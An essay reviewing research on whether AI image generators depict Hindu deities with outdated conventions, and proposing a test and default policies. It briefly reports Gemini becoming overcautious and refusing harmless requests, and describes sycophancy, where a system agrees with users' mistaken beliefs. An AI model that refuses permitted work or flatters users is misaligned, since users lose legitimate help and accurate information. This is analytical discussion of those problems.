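*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* had participants help define what an acceptable picture must contain. In hour-long workshops, ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala discussed pictures of two objects important to their own community. The researchers turned their comments into lists of yes-or-no criteria. An image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met all the criteria for its object.

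Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images. The researchers left out criteria that people disputed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. The finished lists of criteria matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the images, but this is not an independent test because the researchers had used those same verdicts to write the lists.

Leaving out disputed features would be a problem in a study of Saraswati. Everyone might agree that she needs a book and a vina, while some people insist on a blouse and others, like the DNA columnist, don't want one. The list of features would then leave out her clothes, so both the carved goddess and the printed one would pass, and the study would miss any lag.

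Where people do agree, such lists can be demanding. Participants from Kerala insisted that a Kasavu saree, a traditional garment of the state, be white with a gold border, because otherwise "it's just a saree". When the researchers applied the lists to 50 new images of each object from five generators, 12% of the sarees passed, as did 10% of the mridangams (a South Indian drum) and 40% of the guide canes. None of the Kerala racing boats passed. GPT-4o, applying the same criteria, passed 17% of the boats. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 78% to 88% of the images of each object, but it was too lenient for five of the six objects.

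GPT-4o also wrote its own criteria. Its list for the saree overlapped substantially with the community's, but its list for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person.

### One person's rating for a whole community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) avoids disagreement between raters by using only one for each community. The study worked with three disability organisations, which represent people with impaired vision in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. A designated leader from each then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small vision-language model to predict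 those ratings.

The leaders also spoke for others in their communities. The leader for Kenyans with impaired vision, for example, held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months. But the researchers never asked other members to rate the same generated images, so we can't tell how many would have agreed. When this leader rated some of the images again six months later, agreement with the first ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute the changes partly to the leader becoming more critical, because several scores fell after the leader noticed small mistakes.

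On new images, the trained models' scores correlated with the leaders' ratings at 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34 for the best existing scorer. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trained models were still useful as filters. They let through 20% to 50% of the images the leaders had rated badly, while keeping 69% to 90% of the good ones. An untrained version of the same model let through 95% to 100% of the bad ones. The researchers had already removed clearly offensive pictures, so these figures don't show how well the filters would catch a sexualised image of a goddess.

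### Does a low rating mean that a picture is out of date?

Some comments in these studies sound like complaints that the images are out of date. A Ugandan woman in one of the groups that Kiden and colleagues assembled wrote that a "house type does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". The Ugandan pictures showed only rural places and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Pakistani participants saw no contemporary buildings. In five of the eight groups, people said that the clothes came from their culture but were too elaborate and didn't follow current fashion.

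These comments are better evidence of lag than anything in the interviews with worshippers, because the researchers know the prompts and the participants explicitly compared the pictures with the present. They still don't prove lag. Some Ugandans live in thatched houses today, so the pictures could be accurate for only part of the country. An over-decorated costume may never have been everyday dress. Mexican participants blamed the 2017 film *Coco* for colourful decorations that belong to the Day of the Dead, so that cliché may come from a fairly recent film.

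The rating scales can't distinguish between these possibilities. In all four studies, people judged whether a picture was accurate, stereotypical, appropriate or pleasing, but not whether it looked too old or too new. A worshipper who dislikes a carved Saraswati and one who dislikes a pale, modernised Ram could both give a 2 out of 5, and the average would not show how old either convention was.

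People may also rate an image highly because it shows their community as they want it to be seen. Braille notetakers commonly have either an ordinary typing keyboard or a braille one, but the blind participants in the rubric study preferred pictures with braille keyboards because these emphasise tactile culture and support their case for public funding. The Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that teaching them is pointless. A Hindu organisation might have similar reasons to prefer a goddess in a sari, or a carved one, regardless of which images its members hang at home.

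## How to detect the lag in an image model

Detecting a lag requires comparing generated pictures with dated ones, because ratings don't show how old a picture's conventions are. Researchers have published methods for most of the steps, but nobody appears to have combined them to study Hindu deities. The test described here is an illustration, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

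### Traits and reference images

The test starts with a list of visible traits that changed at roughly known times. For Saraswati, these could include cloth above the waist, a landscape in perspective, and a hand that brings the book forward, all of which appear in Ravi Varma's 1894 print. The blouse is less suitable because its history is disputed. Her book and vina appear in both old and new pictures, so they can't date an image, but they help confirm that the model has drawn the right goddess.

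Saraswati's dress can reveal only a very long lag, so researchers could also test Hanuman, whose appearance has changed much more recently.

Researchers then need two sets of real pictures. The older set would contain photographs of dated temple sculptures from several regions, with one photograph per sculpture so that a few famous carvings don't dominate. The newer set would contain devotional pictures that people buy, hang up or share now. Researchers would have to collect these from shops, homes and phones.

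Both sets need to be fairly large. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026), the closest published precedent for this test, collected at least ten examples of each art period to guide the people who checked generated pictures. Ten examples are enough to show a checker what a style looks like, but too few to establish whether a trait appears in 80% or 95% of the works.

### Prompts

Holtermann and colleagues wrote 7,940 prompts about landscapes, animals, buildings, maps and artworks, using four wordings of each request. For art, some prompts named a period and others gave a year within it. People checked 500 of the resulting pictures, which came from five image models. The best model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, applied the requested time correctly in only 46% of cases on average. The art prompts covered only Western styles, and every prompt stated a time, so the study did not measure what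 the models draw when a prompt gives no time.

A test for lag would add undated prompts and compare them with others:

- **No period:** "a picture of the goddess Saraswati"
- **An older period:** "a twelfth-century stone Saraswati from Karnataka"
- **The present:** "a picture of Saraswati of the kind sold in India today"
- **A purpose:** "a picture of Saraswati for a household shrine"

The undated prompt measures the model's default, and the other prompts help explain it. If a model reliably covers the goddess only when the prompt mentions today, it can follow the current norm but doesn't reliably do so by default. If both prompts give the same mixture of covered and uncovered figures, the date may have no effect on the output.

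Researchers should run the prompts in several languages and leave out words such as "traditional" and "sari", which would suggest an answer. They should also save any revised prompt that the product returns, because the revision may have added those words. They should keep every picture, since choosing the best ones would let their own expectations shape the sample.

### A worked example

Suppose the researchers find an uncovered upper body in 90% of the sculptures, 2% of the current devotional prints and 24% of 200 pictures generated from undated prompts. They can locate the generated pictures between the two reference sets with a simple formula:

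position = (generated − current) ÷ (old − current)

= (24 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 22 ÷ 88 = 0.25

A position of 0 means the trait is as common as in current prints, and 1 means it is as common as in the sculptures. At 0.25, it is as common as in a mixture of one quarter sculptures and three quarters prints. This number is not a date, unlike the implicit anchor in the survey studies.

Whether a position of 0.25 counts as a lag depends partly on the definition. The model usually follows the current convention, covering the goddess in 76% of the pictures. But it leaves her uncovered twelve times as often as current prints do, and a user who generates one picture has about a one in four chance of getting the older form. Researchers should decide what position counts as a lag before they see the results.

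The 200 pictures are a sample of what the model could produce, so the 24% is an estimate. Its standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18% to 30%. Putting the unrounded ends of that range into the formula gives a position between about 0.18 and 0.32.

This range treats the 90% and the 2% as exact, although they also come from samples. Medical researchers have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other systems' answers, and gives a range that allows for both kinds of sampling error. With 50 pictures in each reference set, this method widens the range here to about 0.16–0.33.

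A bigger problem is that pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the 200 pictures came from 20 prompts with ten pictures each, and the correlation between pictures from the same prompt was 0.3, the simple range would widen to about 0.12 to 0.38. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in a study of scientific reviews by drawing whole papers at random, recalculating the result, and repeating this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. A test of image models could do the same with whole prompts. Using many prompts with a few pictures each would also help.

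### Why one trait is not enough

In the example, 48 of the 200 pictures show the goddess with an uncovered upper body. This trait alone doesn't show that the model drew on temple sculpture, and the same is true of the sexualised images that worshippers described.

If 40 of the 48 pictures also had sculptural ornament and extra arms placed behind the body, sculpture would be the likely source. If only five did, and most of the others showed a woman posed like a fashion model, the researchers should look for another source.

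The material a figure appears to be made of helps to identify lag in dress. If the image looks like a photograph of a grey stone statue in a niche, a worshipper might accept it as a picture of an old object. An image of a living woman with soft skin who wears only medieval jewellery above the waist is a clearer case of lag, because the model has used the older convention in a modern kind of picture.

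The researchers could calculate a position for each trait, as in this invented example:

| Trait | Sculptures | Current prints | Generated | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered upper body | 90% | 2% | 24% | 0.25 |
| Jewelled hip-belt | 85% | 15% | 36% | 0.30 |
| Stone or bronze surface | 98% | 1% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Four arms | 95% | 92% | 93% | 0.33 |

The positions for dress, ornament and material are similar, as we would expect if about a quarter of the pictures drew on sculpture. The researchers would still need to check that the traits appear in the same pictures. If the hip-belts were mostly on goddesses in saris, the model would be mixing the two conventions.

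The position for four arms is almost uninformative because this trait is nearly as common in prints as in sculptures. Dividing by a difference of only three percentage points magnifies every error, and the 95% range runs from about −0.85 to 1.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same problem for AI graders that can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the variance. Averaging all four positions would therefore be a mistake.

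### Who should code the pictures

People can code most of these traits reliably if they have clear instructions. Holtermann and colleagues trained two people and gave them reference images. For artworks, the pair's agreement was 0.92 on whether a picture matched the requested time, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.31 on whether it contained visual errors. Across the study, the two defined errors differently, and one of them counted any picture that wasn't photorealistic as having an error.

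The term "uncovered" could cause similar trouble, so the instructions would have to specify how to code a thin scarf, a transparent cloth, or a garland that hides the breasts, as in some images of Kali. The same people should code the real and generated pictures in a mixed order, without seeing the prompts. Otherwise they might be stricter with pictures they know came from AI.

Coding a trait is separate from deciding whether it is acceptable. Art historians are best placed to choose the traits and date the older references, while worshippers should say which pictures represent current practice and which departures matter to them. Neither group has to code hundreds of images, since a trained coder doesn't need to be Hindu to see whether a figure has a hip-belt. Coders could still misidentify less obvious traits, such as a sacred thread that looks like a necklace, so a specialist should check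 a sample.

### Why a model should not simply guess the date

It would be cheaper to show each picture to a vision-language model and ask how old its style is. But the best evidence on Indian art suggests that this would work poorly. Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark called TAB-VLM, with 600 multiple-choice questions and a collection of 1,600 Indian artefacts from prehistory to the present. They selected the artefacts from about 220,000 items in online museum collections and sorted them into eight periods. They then tested ten models on six tasks with 100 questions each, giving the models images but no catalogue information. GPT-5.2 had the best overall score:

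| Task | GPT-5.2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Identify materials that were not yet available | 92.1% | 6.25% |
| Choose an object's period from four options | 65.0% | 25% |
| Find the one object of four from a different period | 57.1% | 25% |
| Identify techniques that were available | 56.0% | 6.25% |
| Find the three objects of five that share a period | 45.2% | 10% |
| Put four objects in order of date | 37.2% | 4.2% |
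| Overall | 58.7% | 12.8% |

The weakest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored 19.7% overall. Models often treated wear as a sign of age. For example, GPT-5.2 judged a worn sculpture from the Classical period (200–650) older than a well-preserved Bronze Age seal. This could matter for generated pictures, since an image model can add cracks and stains to a figure in any style.

Ranjan and colleagues also sorted 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers by cause. In 63% of them, the model had recognised the objects but compared their dates incorrectly. Another 29% came from missing or mistaken knowledge, and only 8% from misreading the image. Models thus seem better at identifying what is in a picture than at working out what it implies about time.

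The benchmark is harder than a test of Saraswati in some ways. An ordering counts as correct only if all four objects are in the right place, and GPT-4o's orderings were often nearly right. Of the errors in choosing a period, 68% were off by no more than one period, whereas the medieval sculptures and modern prints in a Saraswati test are centuries apart. But the benchmark's last period runs from 1857 to the present, so its scores don't measure whether a model can tell a print of 1894 from one sold today. The period-choice task also has only six objects from 650–1200, the period of many surviving Saraswatis. GPT-4o misdated all six, but six are too few to support a firm conclusion.

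Nobody seems to have published TAB-VLM scores for models newer than GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and current models may do considerably better. Other benchmarks published in 2026 tested models of a similar age or older and found similar weaknesses. In *ChinaHeritaQA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), naming the period of a Chinese heritage site was the hardest of seven question types for almost every model. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could assign Chinese artefacts to one of five dynasties. GPT-5.2 was right 40% of the time and the best model 50%, compared with 20% for guessing.

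Zhou and colleagues also found that models associate grey pictures with the past. When GPT-5.2 had to choose the earlier of two colour photographs, it was right 77% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers turned the earlier photograph grey, and fell to 57% when they turned the later one grey. A model might therefore date a grey stone Saraswati by her colour rather than her dress. Researchers could check for this by showing the model the same picture with and without colour.

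Dating a style also differs from dating an object. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* trained estimators on works made between 1401 and 2000, and the most accurate was off by about 66 years on average. Another was off by 92 years for sculptures and 56 for paintings. It dated a 1961 pulpit design much too early, apparently because the ornament belonged to an older tradition. Such an answer could be useful in a test for lag, which tries to determine how old a new picture's conventions are. But the study also found that the estimators often seemed to place non-Western works in a European chronology, which makes their estimates unreliable for images of Saraswati.

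### Asking about traits instead

A vision-language model could still help if it only reports whether a trait is visible and researchers supply the dates. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AnachroBench*. They inserted objects such as helicopters and golf carts into photographs from 1870–1929 and asked models whether each scene fitted its stated country and period. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-4o had correctly identified the modern object, it still accepted the scene as historically consistent.

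Park and colleagues then chose 84 difficult pairs of original and altered photographs. GPT-4o judged both pictures correctly in 10.7% of them. This rose to 92.9% when the prompt included the object's name and the period when it was invented or became common. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 72.6% to 91.7%, but Llama 3.2 stayed at 4.8%. So supplying dates can help a great deal, but not with every model. None of the photographs came from India, and the way a sari is draped is a much less obvious clue than a golf cart in 1900.

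Researchers would still have to compare the model's answers with human coding. On pictures from Holtermann and colleagues, the best automatic judge, GPT-5, scored 72 on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while random answers scored 48. The task was to judge whether a picture matched the whole prompt, which is harder than looking for a hip-belt. The comparison should also use generated pictures rather than famous museum pieces, because models may recognise well-known works. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58% when dating buildings whose Wikipedia pages had more than 100,000 views and 24% when the pages had fewer than 100.

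Checking a judge's accuracy on one image generator doesn't show how accurate it will be on another. Fiedler measured how well a judge separated right from wrong biology answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the better model look like the worse one. People should therefore code a sample of images from each generator they want to compare.

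A general quality score should not replace the trait questions, because some automatic scorers favour traditional dress. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) suggests a further check. It compares a judge's scores for potentially harmful images with and without information about the culture concerned, on the expectation that they will differ mainly for harms specific to that culture. A model's answer to whether a goddess's upper body is covered should not depend on the culture named in the prompt. If the answer changes when the prompt mentions Bengali Hindus, the model is probably judging whether the image is acceptable rather than describing it.

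### How a test goes out of date

A test can become less useful even if nobody changes it. *Hatevolution*, a June 2025 study of hate-speech detection, compared 20 language models on four fixed benchmarks and two tests designed to reflect changes in language. One of these two tests used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, when some words were acquiring new meanings. "Gammon", a kind of ham, had become a political insult. GPT-4o had the best average result, but its score for recognising hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022.

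The other test used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained a recently coined word or meaning. Replacing a word with a new one of the same meaning should not affect whether a sentence is hateful, but six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time.

In the study, the models that ranked highest on the fixed benchmarks generally didn't rank highest on the newer tests of changing language. Of the eight rank correlations, which ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, seven were negative. Every 90% interval included zero, so the results give no reliable evidence of a relationship in either direction. The fixed benchmarks agreed better with each other, with an average correlation of 0.36. The tests also differed in their sources and in how people had labelled the sentences, so changes in language may not explain the whole mismatch.

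A fixed list of acceptable pictures of deities would have a similar weakness. A list from 1890 would have left out Ravi Varma's Saraswati, and one from 2014 would have left out Acharya's Hanuman. A developer who kept training a model to match the list could get better scores every year while the model fell further behind current practice. A list of traits that records dates is easier to maintain, because researchers can add a trait or collect new references without discarding older results.

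Researchers should rerun the test whenever a developer replaces the image model or changes the prompt revision or safety filter, because any of these could suddenly change the default image. They could collect new devotional prints once a year for a figure such as Hanuman and less often for Saraswati's dress, and they can reuse the same old sculptures each time. Reusing some prompts would make results comparable between runs, and adding new ones would make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

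Small changes between runs may be due to chance. With 200 independent pictures in each run and a position near 0.25, two results would have to differ by about 0.1 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference would have to be larger if pictures from the same prompt resembled each other.

### Telling lag from disagreement

The worked example assumes that one set of prints represents current practice. Suppose instead that researchers collect current pictures from two groups of worshippers. The upper body is uncovered in 2% of the pictures from group A and 30% of those from group B. The generated pictures, at 24%, have a position of 0.25 for group A but −0.10 for group B:

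(24 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = −0.10

The model seems to lag behind group A, but it shows the older form slightly less often than group B does. Combining equal numbers of pictures from both groups would give a current share of 16% and a position of 0.11, which describes neither group. Researchers should report results separately by region, tradition and purpose, and combine them only if they are similar.

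Researchers would also need evidence that group A once followed the older convention before calling its result a lag. Dated family pictures, old calendars and printers' catalogues from the same region could help show whether it did.

Researchers could also interview worshippers, asking whether each image looks older than, newer than or similar to the ones they use, and separately whether they would accept it. If older people in a group accept an image that younger people reject, the group's norm may be changing. But people's tastes may also change as they age, so researchers would have to ask new samples of each age group the same questions some years later.

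## How to weigh historical fidelity against present expectations

A test might show that a model leaves Saraswati's upper body uncovered in a quarter of its undated pictures. The developer would still have to decide whether to change this, and a museum curator and a worshipper could reasonably give opposite advice.

Their advice would depend on the request. Four examples are useful for comparison:

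- A museum designer asks for a reconstruction of a twelfth-century shrine in Karnataka with its stone Saraswati.
- A worshipper asks for a picture of Saraswati for the altar at home.
- A teacher asks for pictures for a lesson on how Saraswati's image has changed.
- Somebody types "a picture of the goddess Saraswati" and nothing else.

A developer could make the model follow present practice, the historical record or the user's purpose. The developer could also have it show several conventions, or let religious bodies choose one.

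### Present practice and "democratic lag"

When people name something without giving a date, they usually mean it as it is now. Someone who asks for a picture of a London police officer expects today's uniform, not a Victorian one. People worship Saraswati today, so it is natural to read a request for her picture the same way.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) makes a political argument for keeping models up to date. Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would think or do, and judges usually rely on intuition, although they are rarely typical of the people concerned. Arbel, a law professor, proposes that judges check their intuition against language models. To test whether models judge as ordinary people do, Arbel repeated three published experiments on them, collecting nearly 10,000 judgments and using a fresh session for each simulated participant. The models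 generally matched the direction of people's judgments but not the size. Like people, they treated what others usually do as more important to negligence than whether a precaution was worth its cost.

Arbel argues that the reasonable person standard is meant to represent the people it governs, but a model's training data record a society's norms at one moment. A judge who consults the model years later therefore learns about past majorities instead of present ones. Arbel calls this "democratic lag" and compares it to originalism, the doctrine that judges should give a constitution the meaning it had when it was adopted. Arbel asks whether a court in 2025 should judge negligence with a model trained before the #MeToo movement or the pandemic.

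The comparison with originalism supports present practice even more strongly than Arbel suggests. Originalists have a reason to prefer a text's old meaning, because people ratified the text and can amend it. Nobody ratified the medieval depiction of Saraswati, so that reason doesn't apply to a model that falls back on it, though the model still has originalism's main drawback.

Arbel proposes labeling each model with the date its knowledge ends, avoiding models where attitudes are changing fast, and retraining them regularly. These remedies fit Saraswati less well. A user couldn't tell from a "2026" label whether the model follows a convention from 1150 or from 1894, and retraining on data containing both might not change which one it reproduces. Arbel also didn't measure any lag; the evidence that language models lag comes from the survey studies.

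A developer who wants to follow present practice must first find out what it is. Arbel describes how the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims in 2020 using a consumer survey about 25 years old. If a government agency has trouble keeping up with what shoppers understand by one phrase, a developer will struggle to keep up with what worshippers expect of hundreds of deities in dozens of regions. Popularity is also a poor guide to what worshippers want, since the popular image of an angry Hanuman drew complaints.

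The developer can still collect dated devotional pictures of the most commonly requested deities and repeat the collection later. Even a few years out of date, an estimate of present practice based on these pictures would be much better than whatever mix of centuries the model learned from its training data.

### The historical record and the Gemini episode

The historical record has the advantage of not changing when a party wins an election or a group threatens a lawsuit. If developers adjusted every image to avoid complaints, users would eventually find it hard to get accurate images of the past, and some would conclude that artists had always shown goddesses in blouses.

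But the record contains both the twelfth-century carving and Ravi Varma's print, so somebody has to choose between them. Historical fidelity means matching the record for the period a picture depicts, and a bare request names no period to match. A defender of the record can accept this and argue more narrowly that a model should follow the record whenever a request is about the past, and should never present a recent design as ancient.

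Google's Gemini chatbot broke this narrower rule in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people, which makes sense for a prompt such as "someone walking a dog", but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The Verge attributed the soldiers to a filter setting, which makes the problem sound smaller than Google's own account does. In August 2024 Google began restoring pictures of people, first for paying subscribers, with a newer generator called Imagen 3, but kept some limits, including a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals.

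This was the opposite of lag, because a present expectation overrode the historical record when requests named a period. Google's aim was reasonable for undated prompts, but the correction also affected dated ones. A developer who fixed a lag by adding "in a sari" to every prompt about Saraswati would make the same mistake, and the museum designer's twelfth-century shrine would show the goddess in nineteenth-century dress.

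Even the museum designer has an incomplete record, because the stone survives but any cloth and flowers that priests put on it do not. If twelfth-century priests dressed their statues as many priests do now, the designer would have to decide whether to reconstruct a statue as the sculptor carved it or as worshippers saw it.

### The user's purpose

Users generally know what they want a picture for, and a developer usually doesn't. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, a 2026 explanation of the company's rules for its models, argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Similarly, a developer who refused to let a worshipper generate a medieval-style goddess for an altar would be settling a religious question on the worshipper's behalf.

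Das and colleagues give a reason to be careful about deferring to users. Some of their interviewees said that AI systems first gave an idealised account of caste, then repeated the assumption that birth determines caste when someone reworded the prompt. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users, and worry that personalisation can turn one person's preference into religious authority. A user who believes that Saraswati has always worn a blouse might ask for "an authentic ancient Saraswati in a blouse", and a sycophantic system would supply one without comment.

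The system can avoid this without refusing. It can draw the picture as requested and add that surviving medieval carvings look different, whatever the user wants the picture for.

A stated purpose may also leave out relevant details. A user who writes "for my home altar" could live in Dhaka or Chennai, and could be Hindu or Jain. A conversational system could ask, but an image generator that only accepts a prompt and returns a picture would have to guess.

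### Several conventions, with their names

Das and colleagues' proposal for "interpretive alignment" is the most developed argument for showing users more than one convention. They reject aligning a system with "Hinduism" as a single identity. A system can sound Hindu and still fail, as ChatGPT did when a woman asked about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and it told her about the god Ram.

Under their proposal, a system would:

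- say when people disagree about a question;
- name the tradition its answer comes from, and offer other readings where appropriate;
- distinguish between scripture, commentary, popular belief and what people do now;
- admit its limits, and recommend a scholar, elder or practitioner when that would be more helpful;
- avoid speaking as a deity or presenting its output as a blessing or command.

One interviewee said this matters because people with a religious question used to ask a scholar or compare several books, whereas now they type it and get an instant answer. Das and colleagues think more varied training data would help, but not enough if developers keep rewarding confident and agreeable answers. The researchers also don't want systems to treat every view as equally good. They think an answer about caste, for example, should acknowledge the discrimination people experience as well as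 what idealised accounts say.

Das and colleagues wrote most of these recommendations with text in mind. A single picture can't describe two traditions the way a paragraph can, so the proposal needs captions or more than one picture. For the bare request, a system could show a stone figure labelled "in the style of twelfth-century Karnataka" beside a print labelled "after Ravi Varma's design of 1894". A product that returns only one picture could show the user its revised prompt, if that prompt named the style.

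People who want a picture for a greeting card may find captions tiresome. Captions also disappear when people share pictures, and a developer who shows two conventions still leaves out the others. But a short caption takes almost no effort to read and reveals that the system made a choice, which would help the first user even if nobody else saw it. Das and colleagues did not build or test such a system, so we don't know how many users would read the captions.

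### Religious bodies

Worshippers live with the effects of these pictures and know more about their deities than a developer does, so their institutions have a claim to decide how those deities are depicted. The project with three disability organisations shows that a community's representatives can teach a scoring model what they want. A temple could do something similar with approved images of its deity.

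But no institution speaks for all Hindus, and the dispute over the Jagannath film suggests that even people within one temple may disagree. A national council in India might pay little attention to Hindus in Bangladesh. It might also insist on covering the goddess in the museum's medieval shrine, which would alter the historical record to suit present feelings.

These problems are less serious if the bodies advise rather than decide. The temple at Puri is well placed to describe how its own Jagannath looks, and a developer could consult several organisations about Saraswati and publish their disagreements. A default also restricts people much less than a ban does. The Delhi High Court refused to treat offence as proof of obscenity in the Husain case, but a developer can choose an inoffensive default without stopping anyone from asking for something else.

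### Four requests compared

| Approach | Twelfth-century shrine | Home altar | School lesson | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice by default | Carved goddess, since the request gives a date | The form now common in similar homes | Old and new forms, since the lesson is about change | Probably a goddess in a sari |
| Historical record | Carved goddess | No clear answer | Old and new forms, with dates | No clear answer |
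| User's purpose | Carved goddess | The form the user worships; ask if unclear | Old and new forms | Ask or guess |
| Several named conventions | Carved goddess, with a note on what is uncertain | A few forms to choose from | Old and new forms, with dates | Several forms, with captions |
| Religious bodies | Carved goddess, unless the body objects | An approved form | Old and new forms, unless the body objects | An approved form |

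The approaches agree in the shrine and lesson cases, unless a religious body exercises a veto. They nearly agree in the altar case, because someone who wants a picture for worship normally wants one that fits how they worship. That form can't be identified from the historical record, but nothing in the record is a reason to refuse it.

This agreement is useful only if the model follows the request, and Qwen-Image's stereotypes sometimes overrode explicit instructions. A developer should therefore make sure the model can draw both Saraswatis on request before worrying much about which one it draws by default.

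The bare request is the hard case because it gives no date, purpose or tradition. Any single picture favours somebody's expectations.

### Majorities and minorities

Always choosing the most common convention puts all the errors on the same people. Suppose 90% of people who ask for a deity without specifying a convention want convention A and 10% want convention B. A model that always draws A disappoints only the 10% who want B.

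Choosing a convention at random, in proportion to demand, makes this worse. The majority would get the wrong picture 10% of the time and the minority would still get it 90% of the time, so 18% of users would be disappointed overall (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the system shows both pictures, everyone gets one they want.

Arbel notes that language models have a "majoritarian bent", which is useful for checking an elite's intuitions but can entrench the exclusion of minorities. One suggested remedy is to ask a model to answer as members of different minorities and compare the results. But Arbel warns that these simulated answers quickly become less accurate as the group becomes more specific, and should not replace contact with real people. A model that confuses a Bengali saint with Ram is unlikely to answer reliably as a Bengali worshipper.

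One of Arbel's experiments suggests a better way to find out whose expectations a model follows. Arbel asked models the same questions about hidden fees in contracts that the original researchers had asked ordinary people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the models' answers were closer to those of ordinary people. Researchers could similarly ask worshippers and museum curators to choose a picture of Saraswati for the bare request, then see which group's choices the model's default resembles. They would need worshippers from several regions, because an average could again hide a minority.

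### Norms with a colonial past

If British ideas of decency helped put Saraswati in a blouse, following present practice could preserve a colonial norm. Das and colleagues argue that AI can continue colonial patterns even when it includes a religion, by making its gods paler, its goddesses more exotic or its practices more respectable. On this view, the carved form of the goddess might seem the better default because it predates British rule.

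The argument that image models should restore the bare torso because colonial influence covered it is weaker than it seems. The history of the blouse is disputed, and Indian painters, printers and buyers had their own reasons to prefer a covered goddess. Das and colleagues also point out that Hindus reinterpreted their own traditions under colonial conditions. A norm's origin doesn't determine whose norm it is now. Someone whose family has prayed to a goddess in a sari for four generations has a stronger claim to that image than a developer who wants to correct its history. If a foreign company restored the bare torso on worshippers' behalf, it would be another outsider telling Hindus what an authentic goddess looks like.

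The origin of a convention still matters when worshippers dispute it. The man who objected to a pale Ram appealed to the *Ramayana*, so a developer can't defend the pale version just by saying it is common. The colonial history is also a good reason not to call the sari "ancient" in a caption, and to keep the older form easy to request.

### Defaults that change the practice they follow

Das and colleagues worry that repeatedly seeing AI-generated images could gradually change what Hindus recognise as authentic. They compare this to colonial India, where encounters with missionaries and officials helped give some Hindu texts a much larger public role than others. Their interviews show that people fear such a change, not that it has happened.

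A small calculation shows how it might. Suppose that 60% of the devotional pictures in circulation follow convention A and 40% follow B, and that a model exaggerates the majority by squaring the ratio between them. The ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, so 69% of the model's pictures follow A. If the model then supplies a fifth of the next year's pictures and the rest keep the old proportions, A's share rises to 62%:

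0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 69% ≈ 62%

If the developer retrains the model on the new mixture every year and nothing else changes, A's share reaches 72% after five years and 86% after ten. These numbers are invented, and real worshippers might react against the repetition by seeking out B. But the example shows that a model could turn a modest preference into a dominant one even if nobody's tastes change.

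Showing both conventions every time would also change the balance between them. Under the same assumptions, A's share would fall from 60% to 58% in the first year and to about 53% after five, because the model would give B more exposure than it has now. Only a model that matched the existing proportions would keep them unchanged, and doing this one picture at a time would serve the minority badly. A developer therefore has to choose between preserving the current balance and giving every user a suitable picture. Giving users a suitable picture seems more important, since the picture is for them, but developers should record how the balance changes.

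### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The bare request is a small example, at least when an OpenAI model writes the prompt for an image generator.

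According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the Model Spec's five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Under the Spec, the model should also approach questions objectively by default and not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

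Social norms would favour showing the deity in a sari for a home altar, while context would favour following the temple carving for a museum. Objectivity would favour a caption that explains the choice. For a request that states no purpose, the word "relevant" doesn't settle whose norms count.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". He writes that under the new Spec, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. For an image model, covering the possibilities is close to showing several conventions for depicting a deity. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so he thinks they fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

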